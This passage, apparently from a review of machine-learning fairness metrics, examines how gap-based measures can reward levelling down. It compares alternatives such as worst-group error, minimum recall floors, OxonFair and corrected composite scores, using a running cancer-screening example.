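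The charge applies more to the metric than to the whole procedure, because a developer usually looks for the most accurate model within a permitted gap and so does not aim only at equality. But overall accuracy can favour Down over Up, so considering accuracy as well as the gap is not the same as caring about each group's welfare, as a pluralist egalitarian does.

Hertweck and colleagues question whether group fairness metrics express a theory of distributive justice. Such theories usually specify how benefits should be shared among individuals, and real systems never achieve the ideal. They argue that fairness metrics test whether the departures from that ideal fall more heavily on some groups. For example, if every student in a class deserves a B and a biased teacher gives a C to everyone in one small group, the grades vary little overall. The class may therefore look close to the ideal,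 but comparing the groups exposes the bias.

Comparing groups cannot replace testing the ideal. In an example from Hertweck and colleagues, a bank clerk who decides on loans by tossing a coin passes the comparison, but often turns away people who can repay. A small gap shows that no group bears more than its share of the unfairness, but not how much unfairness there is.

Hertweck and colleagues also ask whether group fairness is inherently egalitarian. Existing metrics are egalitarian in the sense that they look for equal departures from an ideal, even if that ideal is sufficientarian, meaning that everyone has enough. For example, a developer might check whether the same share of each group has enough, and the score could improve even if that share fell in every group. Hertweck and colleagues see the minimum rates that Mittelstadt and colleagues propose as a way to avoid this, since minimum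 rates require a certain level in each group rather than equality. They do not settle which test is right. If 100% of one group and 90% of another have enough, some people will call the difference unjust and others will not.

Scoring groups by their averages can also misrepresent the ideal. If 95% of a group have slightly less than they need to survive and 5% have far more, the group's average may be above the threshold even though almost everyone in it is starving. False negative rates avoid this particular problem because they are based on how many patients the clinic misses.

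Supporters of parity can also defend it as a deontic requirement. On this view, a clinic owes the groups equal treatment when it distributes diagnoses, but equal miss rates do not make the world better, so supporters need not find anything good in Down. Whether a gap is wrong may also depend on why it exists. Parfit notes that if we aim for equal shares only to avoid favouritism, we have no reason to correct the result when an honest attempt fails. A gap would then be wrong if the clinic had neglected to collect scans from group B, but perhaps not if it had made every effort and B's tumours were harder to see.

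This defence protects the ideal of parity, but it does not support using the gap as a score. The miss rates do not show whether the clinic was negligent or whether its remedy helped anyone. A deontic egalitarian who thinks B's patients should rise to A's level, rather than A's sink to B's, would want Up to score better than Down, but the gap gives both a perfect score.

Thomsen goes further and argues that there is no moral reason to seek parity for its own sake. Each kind of parity has its own counterexample:

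- Equal shares of positive results: if tumours are more often malignant in one group, even a perfect test fails this condition, and meeting it would mean misdiagnosing people.
- Equal accuracy: a test is right for 99% of majority patients and 95% of minority patients, and nobody can improve the lower figure. The only way to equalise the two is to misdiagnose more majority patients.
- Equal proportions of false positives among the errors: an untreated malignant tumour kills majority patients but not minority patients. The test makes more false positive errors for the majority and more false negative errors for the minority. Equalising the proportions by changing only the majority's results would replace some of their false alarms with fatal mistakes.

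Thomsen infers that a lack of parity cannot be what makes indirect discrimination wrong. The examples do not quite show this, because parity might matter only when some way of achieving it helps the worse-off group. But they do show that nobody should pursue parity without checking how the groups' results change.

Thomsen argues instead that indirect discrimination is bad when, and because, it causes harm. If better training could improve results for the minority without worsening them for the majority, failing to do it harms minority patients, but if no one could improve the minority's results, Thomsen argues, the difference does not harm them in this way. Much then depends on what counts as possible, because a developer who says that better results are impossible with the existing data might have been able to achieve them by paying for more scans.

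Sometimes the developer can improve one group's results only by worsening another's. Thomsen says the same bad result can do more harm to people who are already vulnerable, for example because they are poor, so moving errors between groups can change the total harm even if the number of errors stays the same. Unequal treatment can also stigmatise a group. Thomsen imagines a hospital that uses a classifier to diagnose majority patients and a coin toss to diagnose minority patients. If this became known, minority patients would reasonably feel humiliated, and others might take it as evidence that minority patients mattered less. Thomsen accepts that developers have a reason to promote equality if this prevents more harm of these kinds than it causes by lowering accuracy.

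### Goods that people compete for

Taking something from a better-off group is easiest to justify when someone else gets it. A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others, as with food or a hospital bed, and positional if its value depends on how one compares with others, as with a place in a ranking. In Thomsen's example, a university admits the 100 applicants whom a classifier ranks highest. If the classifier overrates an applicant from group A, someone else may lose a place. Correcting group A's rankings downwards can therefore help people in group B, even if their own scores do not change.

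This correction lowers A's admission rate, but it is not levelling down, because A's loss makes B's gain possible. Mittelstadt and colleagues give a similar example from college sport. American colleges have spent far more on prestigious men's teams than on women's teams. Most could not afford to raise every team's budget to the highest level, so they may have to cut the men's budget to pay for the women's.

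A correct diagnosis is different, because if the clinic finds a cancer in A, this does not make any cancer in B harder to find. Even when follow-up appointments are scarce, ignoring a patient in A helps B only if someone in B gets the appointment.

### Unjust advantages

Some advantages are unjust even when removing them gives nobody else an immediate benefit. Mittelstadt and colleagues mention a university that admits only graduates of all-male schools. Dropping this rule takes a privilege from those graduates, but it also lets women compete for places. The privilege is a barrier to others, so removing it does more than make the groups more equal.

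A medical screen may also work better for one group because of past injustice, for example if its developers trained it mostly on scans of white patients. The developers should then collect more scans from Black patients. But white patients with cancer do not exclude anyone else from care by receiving a correct diagnosis. The injustice is the neglect of Black patients, and missing more cancers in white patients would not repair it.

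### What a loss expresses

Jackson, Mississippi, was under an order to desegregate its public facilities, and it closed its public swimming pools instead of integrating them. The US Supreme Court upheld the closure in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), partly because the city had no duty to run pools. The closure made Black and white residents equal as measured by their access to public pools.

The city had run four pools for white residents and one for Black residents, so the closure resembles Both Worse. It also did harm beyond the loss of the pools. Mittelstadt and colleagues, drawing on the legal scholar Deborah Brake, argue that levelling down can show that an advantaged group would rather lose a benefit than share it. In Jackson, closing the pools expressed the same contempt for Black residents as segregation had. A relational egalitarian can therefore condemn the closure more strongly than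 someone who considers only the lost swimming.

In *Cazares v. Barber*, a student sued after the National Honor Society turned her away over her pregnancy, marital status and living situation. She won, and the school district responded by cancelling the ceremony and leaving the programme. She gained nothing, and other students could blame her for their loss. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that people who bring equality claims usually want to share a benefit, not abolish it.

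A hospital that lowers A's results to match B's may not intend any insult, but it is hard to see how this would show B more respect. If the coin-tossing hospital in Thomsen's example began tossing coins for everyone, it would no longer single out minority patients, and some of the stigma might fade, but their diagnoses would be no better. If the classifier worked for minority patients, the hospital could remove both the stigma and the errors by using it for everyone. Even if the hospital could not raise both groups to the same standard, it would need evidence that the reduction in stigma outweighed the additional missed cancers before tossing coins for everyone.

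### Pressure to fix the problem

Levelling down can also put pressure on people with the power to change things. In *A v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), the House of Lords considered a law that let the British government detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. It ruled that the law was discriminatory because British suspects could be just as dangerous.

Mittelstadt and colleagues write that the government responded by extending indefinite detention to British nationals. But Parliament replaced the detention power in 2005 with control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on suspects of any nationality. This change was closer to Middle than to Down, because the law became less severe for foreign suspects and more severe for British ones. Whether the British suspects' loss was levelling down depends on whether the government could have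 released the foreign suspects without gaining new powers over citizens.

If the government had extended detention to British suspects as well, the foreign suspects would still have stayed in prison. But voters are more likely to oppose a harsh law if it could apply to them, so they might have pressed Parliament to repeal it. This argument values equality for what it may lead to, and it fails if Parliament keeps the law.

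Benton County, Oregon, used this kind of pressure deliberately in 2004, when it stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry. According to Brake, whom Mittelstadt and colleagues quote, gay and lesbian residents understood the suspension as support for their cause. It was temporary, and it treated their relationships as equal to others. Different-sex couples could still get a licence in another county, so the suspension burdened them little. It did not win marriage rights quickly. Oregon's voters banned same-sex marriage that November, and it became legal in the state only in 2014.

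Jackson and Benton County both withdrew a benefit from everyone, so both would score the same on a gap metric. They differ morally in their reasons, in how long the loss would last, and in whether the people who had been excluded supported the withdrawal.

Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could use similar pressure. A company might tolerate a classifier that works badly for a small group as long as it works well for most of its customers. If the developer temporarily made the classifier worse for the majority, the company would have a commercial reason to pay for improvements. But a fairness constraint does not create this pressure by itself. The company has to know that the developer made the results worse, and why, and it may accept the weaker model because its gap is zero.

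This tactic is particularly hard to defend in medicine. A couple can marry a few months later, but a patient whose cancer goes undetected for that long may no longer be curable. The developer could instead pressure the clinic by refusing to release the model until the model found enough of B's cases. Withholding it also harms patients if it is better than the clinic's current method, but doctors would know they didn't have it and could keep looking for cancer in other ways. With a deliberately weakened model, they would send some of A's patients home with a false all-clear.

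## Scoring the worst-off group and setting minimum rates

A developer who withholds a model until it finds enough of B's cases is judging it by B's own results rather than by B's gap with A. Two simple alternatives to a gap metric are also based on groups' own results. Worst-group error is the highest error rate of any group. A minimum rate constraint requires every group to reach a stated rate, such as a recall of 0.7.

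### Worst-group error

| Model | FNR in A | FNR in B | Gap | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 10% | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| Middle | 20% | 20% | 0 | 20% |
| Wide | 2% | 25% | 23 points | 25% |
| Start | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 30% |
| Down | 30% | 30% | 0 | 30% |
| Both Worse | 40% | 40% | 0 | 40% |

The four models with a gap of zero now score from 10% to 40%. Both Worse comes last, and Wide beats Start because B's miss rate is lower. Start and Down tie, as they did under maximin.

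A developer can also train a model to have the lowest possible worst-group error. This is the minimax objective:

minimise, over all available models h, the largest E_k(h)

where E_k(h) is the error of model h in group k. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, show that every group does at least as well under this objective as under a requirement of equal errors. Suppose the best model with equal errors is wrong 35% of the time in each group. The minimax model has the lowest worst-group error available, so its own cannot be above 35%, and no group's error can be higher than the worst group's. The guarantee does not extend to the model the developer started with, under which the better-off group may have had fewer errors.

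Their algorithm, MinimaxFair, repeatedly gives more weight to the groups that are doing badly:

1. Give each group a weight equal to its share of the data.
2. Train the model with the lowest weighted sum of group errors.
3. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × E_k), where η is a step size.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The final classifier picks one of the resulting models at random for each decision.

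Suppose groups A and B start with equal weights, η is 1, and the first model has an error rate of 10% on A and 30% on B. A's weight grows by a factor of 1.11 and B's by 1.35, so B's share of the total weight rises from 50% to 55%. B's share keeps growing as long as B has the higher error rate.

With K groups, the worst-group error is within m of the best possible value after ln K / (2m²) rounds. For two groups and a margin of five percentage points, that is 139 rounds. The proof assumes that step 2 always finds the best weighted model, which is realistic for linear regression. No efficient method is guaranteed to do this for classification errors, so the algorithm is only a heuristic there.

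Diana and colleagues compared the two objectives on the COMPAS data, which record whether defendants in a Florida county reoffended within two years. They protected groups defined by race and by sex at the same time. The minimax model's error rates ranged from about 29.5% to 32.5% across groups, while the model with equal errors was wrong 38% to 39% of the time in every group, so equalizing errors harmed even the worst-off group. On data about bicycle rentals in Seoul, with the four seasons as groups, the results differed only in that equalizing raised the errors for winter and autumn. The COMPAS figures come from the training data, so they show which models the two objectives favour but not how well those models would predict new cases.

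### Breaking ties

The tie between Start and Down matters more when there are many groups, because worst-group error measures only one of them. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) proposes breaking such ties by the next-worst group. Among the models with the lowest worst-group error, the developer picks those with the lowest error for their second-worst group, and so on. Start and Down both have a worst-group error of 30%, but the other group's error is 10% under Start and 30% under Down, so the developer picks Start. Parfit thought this tie-break fitted Rawls's reasoning best.

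A change that harms one group and helps nobody always scores worse under the ordered-list comparison. No error in the list goes down and at least one goes up, so the first difference between the old and new lists is an increase.

However, the rule can be unstable when it is applied to estimated errors. In an example from the same paper, one model has errors of 50%, 50% and 0% in three groups, and another has 50.2%, 0% and 50%. (The paper uses an arbitrarily small amount in place of 0.2 points.) The exact rule chooses the first model. But if the developer slightly overestimates the lowest possible worst-group error and allows 50.1%, the rule also allows a coin toss for each person to choose between the models, which gives errors of 50.1%, 25% and 25%. The rule prefers this mixture because it halves the second-highest error. An overestimate of 0.1 points therefore raises the third group's error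 from 0% to 25%. To address this, the paper defines an approximate version of the rule that tolerates small errors. It proves that a model that meets this definition on a large enough sample of each group will probably also meet it in the wider population.

Another problem remains even with exact figures. A model that missed 29% of cases in both groups would beat Start, with or without the tie-break, although it would find only one more patient in B and 19 fewer in A. If no other model could find that extra patient, A's loss would not count as levelling down, but few clinics would want the exchange.

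Diana and colleagues' earlier paper describes a way to avoid this problem. The developer sets a ceiling for the worst-group error instead of minimising it, then minimises overall error among the models that stay below the ceiling. With a ceiling of 30%, both Start and the 29% model qualify, and if they raise the same number of false alarms, the clinic keeps Start.

### Minimum rates

Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend the same kind of limit for recall, precision and selection rates. For recall, the task is to find the most accurate model for which

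recall of group k ≥ r, for every group k

where r is the floor. Unlike a gap constraint, this gives the developer no credit for lowering anybody's recall.

If each group has its own threshold, the clinic can set each one separately. It starts with the group's most accurate threshold and lowers it only if recall is below the floor, stopping when recall reaches the floor. The table compares the results when the clinic begins at Start, using the earlier approximation that the loss of accuracy grows with the square of each shift.

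| Requirement | FNR in A | FNR in B | Missed cases | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal recall | 20% | 20% | 40 | 100 |
| Recall of at least 0.8 | 10% | 20% | 30 | 50 |
| Recall of at least 0.9 | 10% | 10% | 20 | 200 |

A floor of 0.8 helps group B exactly as much as equal recall does, but reduces accuracy by half as much because the clinic doesn't also raise group A's threshold. Closing the gap by levelling up reduces accuracy by twice as much as equal recall does, and Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that levelling up usually sacrifices more accuracy for a given gap.

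An experiment on the Adult income data varied the two groups' thresholds to compare shrinking the gap in selection rates with raising the minimum rate. As the allowed gap shrank, the better-off group's rate fell, and the model with no gap made the same decision for everyone. As the minimum rate increased, the worse-off group's rate rose until it matched the other group's, and then both rose together with the gap close to zero. Accuracy fell steeply as the minimum approached 100%, because more than three-quarters of the people in the data are truly negative. True negative rates followed a similar pattern.

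They then compared three ways of helping women, whom the original model selected much less often than men. Standard demographic parity raised women's selection rate but lowered men's, and it was the only one of the three that made the model less accurate for men. A minimum rate equal to the one women reached under parity gave women the same benefit, left men's rate unchanged and kept overall accuracy higher. A higher minimum, equal to men's original rate, closed the gap without lowering men's rate but reduced accuracy more than the lower minimum did.

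These results come from the training data, since the test data gave noisier curves. They show what each requirement rewards, but not how reliably a minimum rate would hold for new people. There were also too few positive cases for a clear plot of recall, the rate that matters most in the clinic.

### OxonFair

*OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) turned this approach into a general toolkit. The user chooses a measure to maximise and a constraint, for example accuracy subject to a recall of at least 0.7 in every group. OxonFair then tries many combinations of group thresholds and returns the best one that meets the constraint, or the one that comes closest if none does. It uses validation data, which the model has not trained on, so it can work with neural networks that make no errors on their training data. If group membership is unavailable when a decision is made, a second classifier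 estimates it.

The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of groups. On the Adult data, a search for demographic parity took 0.8 seconds with four racial groups and 43 seconds with five.

A floor alone does not always prevent levelling down. Start and Down both satisfy a recall floor of 0.7. If Down raised 30 fewer false alarms than Start, it would make 170 errors compared with Start's 180, and a search for the most accurate model would choose Down. Delaney and colleagues warn that a floor can lower some groups' recall in this way when the original model was not well tuned for the chosen objective. OxonFair therefore has an option, `force_levelling_up`, that lets a group's selection rate rise but not fall. With a single threshold per group, selecting more people can never reduce recall, so the option rules out Down.

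The option protects people from being missed but not from false alarms. It also prevents the clinic from moving appointments from group A to group B when it has no spare appointments.

Delaney and colleagues also measured how much floors reduce accuracy on CelebA, the set of celebrity photographs that Zietlow and colleagues used. The table gives average accuracy over 26 attributes when recall must reach a floor for both men and women.

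| Method | Floor of 0.50 | Floor of 0.75 | Floor of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0% | 84.5% | 77.6% |
| Training that hides sex from the network | 87.8% | 82.4% | 75.2% |
| Separate outputs for each sex | 89.2% | 86.2% | 79.8% |
| OxonFair | 89.9% | 87.3% | 81.8% |

Raising the minimum rate from 0.50 to 0.90 lowered accuracy by eight points with OxonFair and by more than eleven with ordinary training. The other methods had to reach the minimum by moving one threshold for everyone, which also changes decisions in the group that already meets it. Part of OxonFair's advantage therefore comes from treating men and women differently, and Delaney and colleagues note that this may be inappropriate in some settings for legal or ethical reasons.

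### When decisions change the population

All these comparisons treat the population as fixed. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo ask what happens when a lender's decisions change the next round of applicants. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score, and defaulting lowers it. The lender puts some weight on fairness and the rest on its own losses. Fairness means either a low rejection rate for the worst-off group or a small gap between the groups' rejection rates.

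They prove that increasing the weight on the worst-off group never lowers any group's approval rate, while increasing the weight on the gap can lower the better-off group's rate. In a simulation based on American credit scores, both versions approved more Black applicants. The worst-group version kept the score threshold for white applicants at about 600, while the gap version raised it to 700 when fairness had a weight of about 0.4.

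In this simulation, repaying a loan raised an applicant's score by 75 points, defaulting lowered it by 150, and being rejected lowered it by 50. Under the worst-group version, a small weight on fairness reduced the lender's later losses, because some of the newly approved applicants repaid and became safer customers. Under the gap version, the lender's later losses were lowest when it ignored fairness. When it did weigh fairness, it lost more by turning away white applicants, who made up 88% of the population, than it gained by approving more Black applicants.

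The benefit to the lender depended on how much repayment helped borrowers. When repayment added 37.5 points, every weight below about 0.09 was worse than some other weight for either the lender or the worst-off group, and no better for the other. This threshold was about 0.19 when repayment added 75 points and about 0.27 when it added 150.

But approval can also harm people. In another simulation, repayment did not raise scores and default still lowered them by 150 points. Giving more weight to the worst-off group then made the lender's later decisions more accurate, but only because Black applicants had become less likely to repay. Many had defaulted on the new loans, so rejecting them was now correct. A worst-group score based on rejections does not capture this harm because it counts every approval as a gain. The model covers only one round of decisions, and real borrowers may not follow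 its simple rules.

### Labelling everyone positive

The rule that flags everyone has a worst-group false negative rate of 0%, so it meets any recall floor despite its 1,800 false alarms. Diana and colleagues acknowledge that such a rule makes it trivial to minimise the worst false negative rate alone.

The usual remedy is to cap one type of error and minimise overall error. When Diana and colleagues capped every group's false positive rate on the COMPAS data at 5%, overall error was 39%. Lowering the cap to zero, which can be met by predicting that nobody will reoffend, raised it to 44%. Goethals and colleagues add that the number of positives is usually limited in practice anyway, because follow-up tests can cause harm and appointments are limited.

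Another solution is to include false alarms in the score. The worst of Start's four error rates is B's false negative rate of 30%. By the same measure, tossing a coin scores 50%, and flagging everyone or clearing everyone scores 100%. Delaney and colleagues used this kind of score on the Adult data, taking the lowest of men's and women's recall and true negative rates. On test data, OxonFair raised it from 59.6% to 80.5%, while overall accuracy fell from 86.6% to 84.6%. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) applies a similar idea during training. In each batch of images, the method finds the subgroup whose ill members get the lowest average score from the network and the subgroup whose healthy members get the highest, and penalises the network for both.

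### Groups that are hard to predict

Sometimes the available data aren't good enough to predict the cases of one group, B, well, so the worst-group error stays high whatever the developer does. If this doesn't harm the other groups, the tie-break is enough, because once B's error can't be reduced further, the developer turns to reducing A's. Problems arise when small gains for B require large losses for A.

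Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, prove that this loss has no upper limit when resources are scarce. Suppose the clinic has only 100 appointments. Its scores identify A's 100 patients perfectly, but in B they are no better than chance, so an appointment there has a one in ten chance of going to a patient.

| Rule | Appointments for A and B | Patients found in A and B | Total found |
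|---|---|---|---|
| Find the most patients | 100, 0 | 100, 0 | 100 |
| Do the best for the worst-off group | 9, 91 | 9, 9 | 18 |
| Maximise the product of the two results | 50, 50 | 50, 5 | 55 |

Helping the worst-off group as much as possible makes the clinic miss 82 patients it could have found. Bachmat and Livni Navon prefer the third rule, a version of what economists call proportional fairness, and prove an upper limit on the loss it causes. They also suggest that comparisons between groups count only the patients the clinic could have found in each group by giving that group every appointment. That is 100 patients in A and ten in B, so splitting the appointments equally finds half of each.

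Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, use a similar idea for prediction errors in general. They score each group by

(baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

and maximise the lowest score. The baseline is a simple default, such as predicting the average for everyone. They tested this by predicting the incomes of workers in North Dakota from their age, which could improve predictions about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. An existing method minimises the largest shortfall from any group's best possible result, in absolute terms. It achieved 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers but −74% for white workers, whose predictions became worse than the baseline. The relative score gave both groups 57%.

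These remedies treat what is achievable for each group as fixed, so they can make a clinic look fair when it should be paying for better scans of B. Worst-group error at least keeps the problem visible, so it is worth reporting even when it is a poor training target.

### Small groups

The highest of several estimates tends to be too high. Suppose ten groups all have a true miss rate of 20%, but the test data contain only 20 ill people from each. The standard error of each group's measured rate is then about nine percentage points, and the worst group's measured rate will typically be about a third. A developer might put a lot of effort into helping a group whose rate was high only by chance, and a different group may come last in the next sample.

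Diana and colleagues show that how much the worst-group error differs between training data and new data depends mainly on the size of the smallest group. In a test on internet connections grouped by network protocol, the worst-group error was 0.22% in training and 0.29% on new data. The difference was small because the dataset was large, but the protocol with the highest error in training was not the one with the highest error on new data. Delaney and colleagues had much more trouble with abusive messages on social media, where the small number of positive examples made their estimates unstable.

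Switching back to a gap metric would not help, because a gap also depends on the lowest estimate. It is better to collect more data from small groups and require the whole confidence interval, not only the estimate, to lie above the floor. A developer can do this without deciding that those groups matter more. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) treats the amount of data from a group and the weight on its errors as separate choices.

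### Choosing the floor

People have to decide whether a recall of 0.7 is good enough, because the data can't determine that. Mittelstadt and colleagues see this as an advantage, since it forces people to discuss how much harm is acceptable. Goethals and colleagues point out that hospitals and data scientists often have to agree on an acceptable overall recall before they use a screening model, and could choose a minimum recall for each group in the same way. People who require only a zero gap still accept some level of harm, but that level depends on whichever model is most accurate.

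Diana and colleagues' procedure can help in choosing a limit on worst-group error. They first find the lowest worst-group error that any available model can achieve, and then the worst-group error of the most accurate model. Any sensible limit lies between the two. They train models for a series of limits in this range and plot the overall error of each, so the people responsible can see how much a stricter limit would raise overall error. A company could still choose a limit its model already meets, but this is easier to detect if it has to publish the limit and its reasons before testing.

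A floor also ignores differences above it. With a recall floor of 0.7, a model that finds 99% of A's cases and 70% of B's passes, and so does one that finds 70% of both. A sufficientarian may accept this, but an egalitarian will not. Passing a floor does not settle legal questions either. An employer who must select at least 10% of each group could select 18% of one and 12% of another, a ratio of 0.67, below the four-fifths mark.

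The clinic can still use the gap as a warning sign. If it finds a way to catch more of group B's cases at a reasonable cost, it can raise the minimum rate to the new level. If it finds no such way, it has no reason to miss more of group A's cases to close the gap.

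## Scores that add each group's own results to the gap

A minimum rate ignores differences above that minimum, so it does not suit Parfit's moderates, who value both equality and good results. The simplest score that includes both adds each group's own results to the gap.

### How much weight the gap can carry

Let a be the better-off group's error rate and b the worse-off group's. If the two groups count equally, the score is

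score = ½(a + b) + λ(b − a)

where λ is the weight on the gap and a lower score is better. Many training methods have roughly this form. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025), for example, adds weighted penalties for disparities to the ordinary training loss.

Collecting the terms shows what the score does with each group's errors:

score = (½ − λ)a + (½ + λ)b

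If λ is below one half, both coefficients are positive, so every Pareto improvement lowers the score. At one half, the coefficient of a is zero and the score equals the worst-group error. Above one half, the coefficient of a is negative, so the score improves whenever the better-off group's results get worse, even if the other group gains nothing. The table gives the scores of the six screening models in percentage points.

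| Model | Mean FNR | Gap | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wide | 13.5 | 23 | 19.3 | 25 | 36.5 |
| Middle | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Start | 20 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
| Down | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Both Worse | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

With a weight of 0.25, cutting B's miss rate by one point counts three times as much as cutting A's by one point, and Start scores better than Down. With a weight of 1, Down scores better than both Start and Wide, although it misses 33 more patients than Wide. Both Worse ties with Start at this weight and scores better than Start at any higher weight.

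A weight below one half can also keep the score from rewarding some changes that harm one group much more than they help the other. The earlier model that missed 29% of cases in both groups had a lower worst-group error than Start, but on this score it ranks below Start at any weight below 0.45.

Hu and Chen describe a social planner who gives each person a welfare weight between 0 and 1, based on how much a gain to that person matters. A score with λ above the limit of one half gives the better-off group a negative weight, which is outside that range.

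The limit of one half applies only to two equally weighted groups. If the score starts from the overall error rate, the coefficient of a is the better-off group's share of the population minus λ, so λ must not exceed that share. In the larger clinic, where group A was 2% of the people, missing more of A's cases would improve the score for any λ above 0.02. With K equally weighted groups and a gap between the highest and lowest rates, the limit is 1/K, or about 0.08 for 12 groups.

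These limits apply to error rates, but training methods often use cross-entropy, a loss that depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the correct answers. Cross-entropy is on a different scale, so a penalty weight of 0.5 has no special meaning for it, and a developer has to check each group's error rates after training.

### Composite scores in medical imaging

Researchers in medical imaging often combine performance and fairness by division. They usually measure performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen ill person a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5. *FairEnc* (2026), which presents a model for detecting glaucoma, defines the equity-scaled AUC as

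ES-AUC = AUC / (1 + sum over groups of |AUC − the group's AUC|)

*People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) uses it to measure fairness. *EQPO* (2025) says that equity-scaled metrics favor models with high performance and low variance across groups.

They can also reward levelling down. Applying the same formula to recall gives Start 0.8 / 1.2, or 0.67, and Down 0.7 / 1, or 0.70. Write p for the better-off group's result and q for the worse-off group's. If the overall figure is the average of the two, the score is

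½(p + q) / (1 + p − q)

This falls as p rises whenever q is above one half. An overall AUC is not exactly the average of the groups' AUCs, but any useful model has AUCs above one half, so better results for the better-off group will usually lower the model's score.

*FairREAD* (2024) uses a score called FATE, which is the relative change in performance since ordinary training minus the relative change in the gap. Suppose Start is the ordinary model and performance is measured by recall. Both Worse lowers recall by 25% and the gap by 100%, so it scores 0.75. Wide raises recall by 8% and the gap by 15%, so it scores −0.07. A worse model can also score higher when performance is measured by AUC. If the ordinary model has an AUC of 0.8 and a gap between the groups, a model that guesses at random, with an AUC of 0.5 and no gap, gets −0.375 + 1, or 0.625, while the ordinary model gets zero by definition.

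*Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) compares each model with a baseline on AUC and the AUC gap separately, and requires the model to pass both tests. If passing means that performance does not fall and the gap does not grow, this rules out both Down and Wide, whose gap is larger than Start's.

### Differential fairness

Composite scores have also come out of work on intersectional groups, such as Black women under 45. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) introduced differential fairness, which limits the ratio between any two groups' rates:

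e^(−ε) ≤ rate of group g / rate of group h ≤ e^ε, for all groups g and h

Here e is about 2.718, and a smaller ε means a stricter limit. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) describes this as the four-fifths rule with a sliding scale instead of a fixed 80%. A ratio of 0.8 corresponds to an ε of 0.22. Start's selection rates of 18% and 12% have a ratio of 1.5, so they meet the limit only if ε is at least 0.41.

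If the definition holds for every combination of sex, race and age, it also holds for men and women as a whole, with the same ε. This is because the rate for all women is a weighted average of the rates for smaller groups of women, so it cannot lie outside their range. The definition also protects groups of any size, although very small groups provide too little data for reliable estimates.

Later work extended the definition from selection rates to recall and other rates. According to *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), the definition's developers noted that an ε of zero corresponds to "perfect fairness". Both Worse would meet that standard.

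### Alpha-intersectional fairness

Maheshwari and colleagues wanted to keep the advantages of differential fairness without its tolerance for levelling down. In their example, it ranks a model with recalls of 0.50 and 0.60 above one with recalls of 0.65 and 0.95. Their replacement, alpha-intersectional fairness, adds a term for the worst-off group's own results. If a and b are the error rates of the best-off and worst-off groups, the printed formula amounts to

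IF = α × b + (1 − α) × a/b

where α is between 0 and 1 and a lower score counts as fairer.

This formula contains a mistake. Its relative term, a/b, equals 1 when the groups have the same error rate, which is its highest and therefore worst value. In the paper's example, the model with lower recalls has a b of 0.50 and an a/b of 0.80, while the other model has a b of 0.35 and an a/b of 0.14. The second model scores better on both terms, so the formula rates it fairer for every α, yet the paper reports that the ranking changes at an α of 0.81.

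That figure is correct if the relative term is 1 − a/b. The two scores are then equal when

0.50α + 0.20(1 − α) = 0.35α + 0.86(1 − α)

which gives an α of about 0.81. Below this value, the model that is worse for both groups counts as fairer.

Maheshwari and colleagues recommend an α of 0.75 when errors harm some groups more than others, or when past exclusion has made the data on disadvantaged groups unreliable. They recommend 0.25 when no group is much worse off, or when a law requires similar outcomes, and 0.5 when there is no reason to choose either. All three values are below 0.81, so anyone who corrects the formula and follows this advice will still choose the worse model in the example that motivated the score.

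The table shows both versions applied to the screening models with an α of 0.75, the recommended value that gives most weight to the worst-off group.

| Model | FNR in A and B | As printed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 10%, 10% | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Middle | 20%, 20% | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Down | 30%, 30% | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Both Worse | 40%, 40% | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Start | 10%, 30% | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Wide | 2%, 25% | 0.21 | 0.42 |

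As printed, the formula ranks Start above Up, so a clinic that found 20 more patients in B without losing any in A would get a worse score. The corrected version ranks Both Worse above Start and puts Wide last. It also ranks Down above Start for every α below 1, because the two models have the same worst-group error but only Start has a gap.

No α below 1 fixes this. The better-off group's error rate appears only in the relative term, so raising it towards b always improves the corrected score. The paper considers using the average of the two groups' results in the absolute term, which would have made the better-off group's results count there too. It rejects the average because the highest score might then come from a pair other than the best-off and worst-off groups.

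When α is zero, the corrected formula also does not reproduce the ranking given by differential fairness, although the paper says it should. Differential fairness uses the ratio of success rates, while this formula uses the ratio of error rates, and the two ratios can rank models in opposite orders.

### What the benchmark found

The paper's experiments are more useful than its formula. Maheshwari and colleagues compared four fairness methods with ordinary training on four tasks: recognising smiles in CelebA photographs, detecting hate speech in tweets, and predicting anxiety and numeracy from people's written answers. The groups were combinations of attributes such as sex, race and age.

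The paper reports recall and false positive rates for the best-off and worst-off groups, which gives 32 comparisons with ordinary training. The worst-off group did better in 17 of these and worse in 14, with one tie. Both groups did worse in ten comparisons. The results support the paper's conclusion that the methods brought no consistent improvement over the simple baseline. They do not show that any one method is harmful, because many of the differences are no larger than the variation between training runs.

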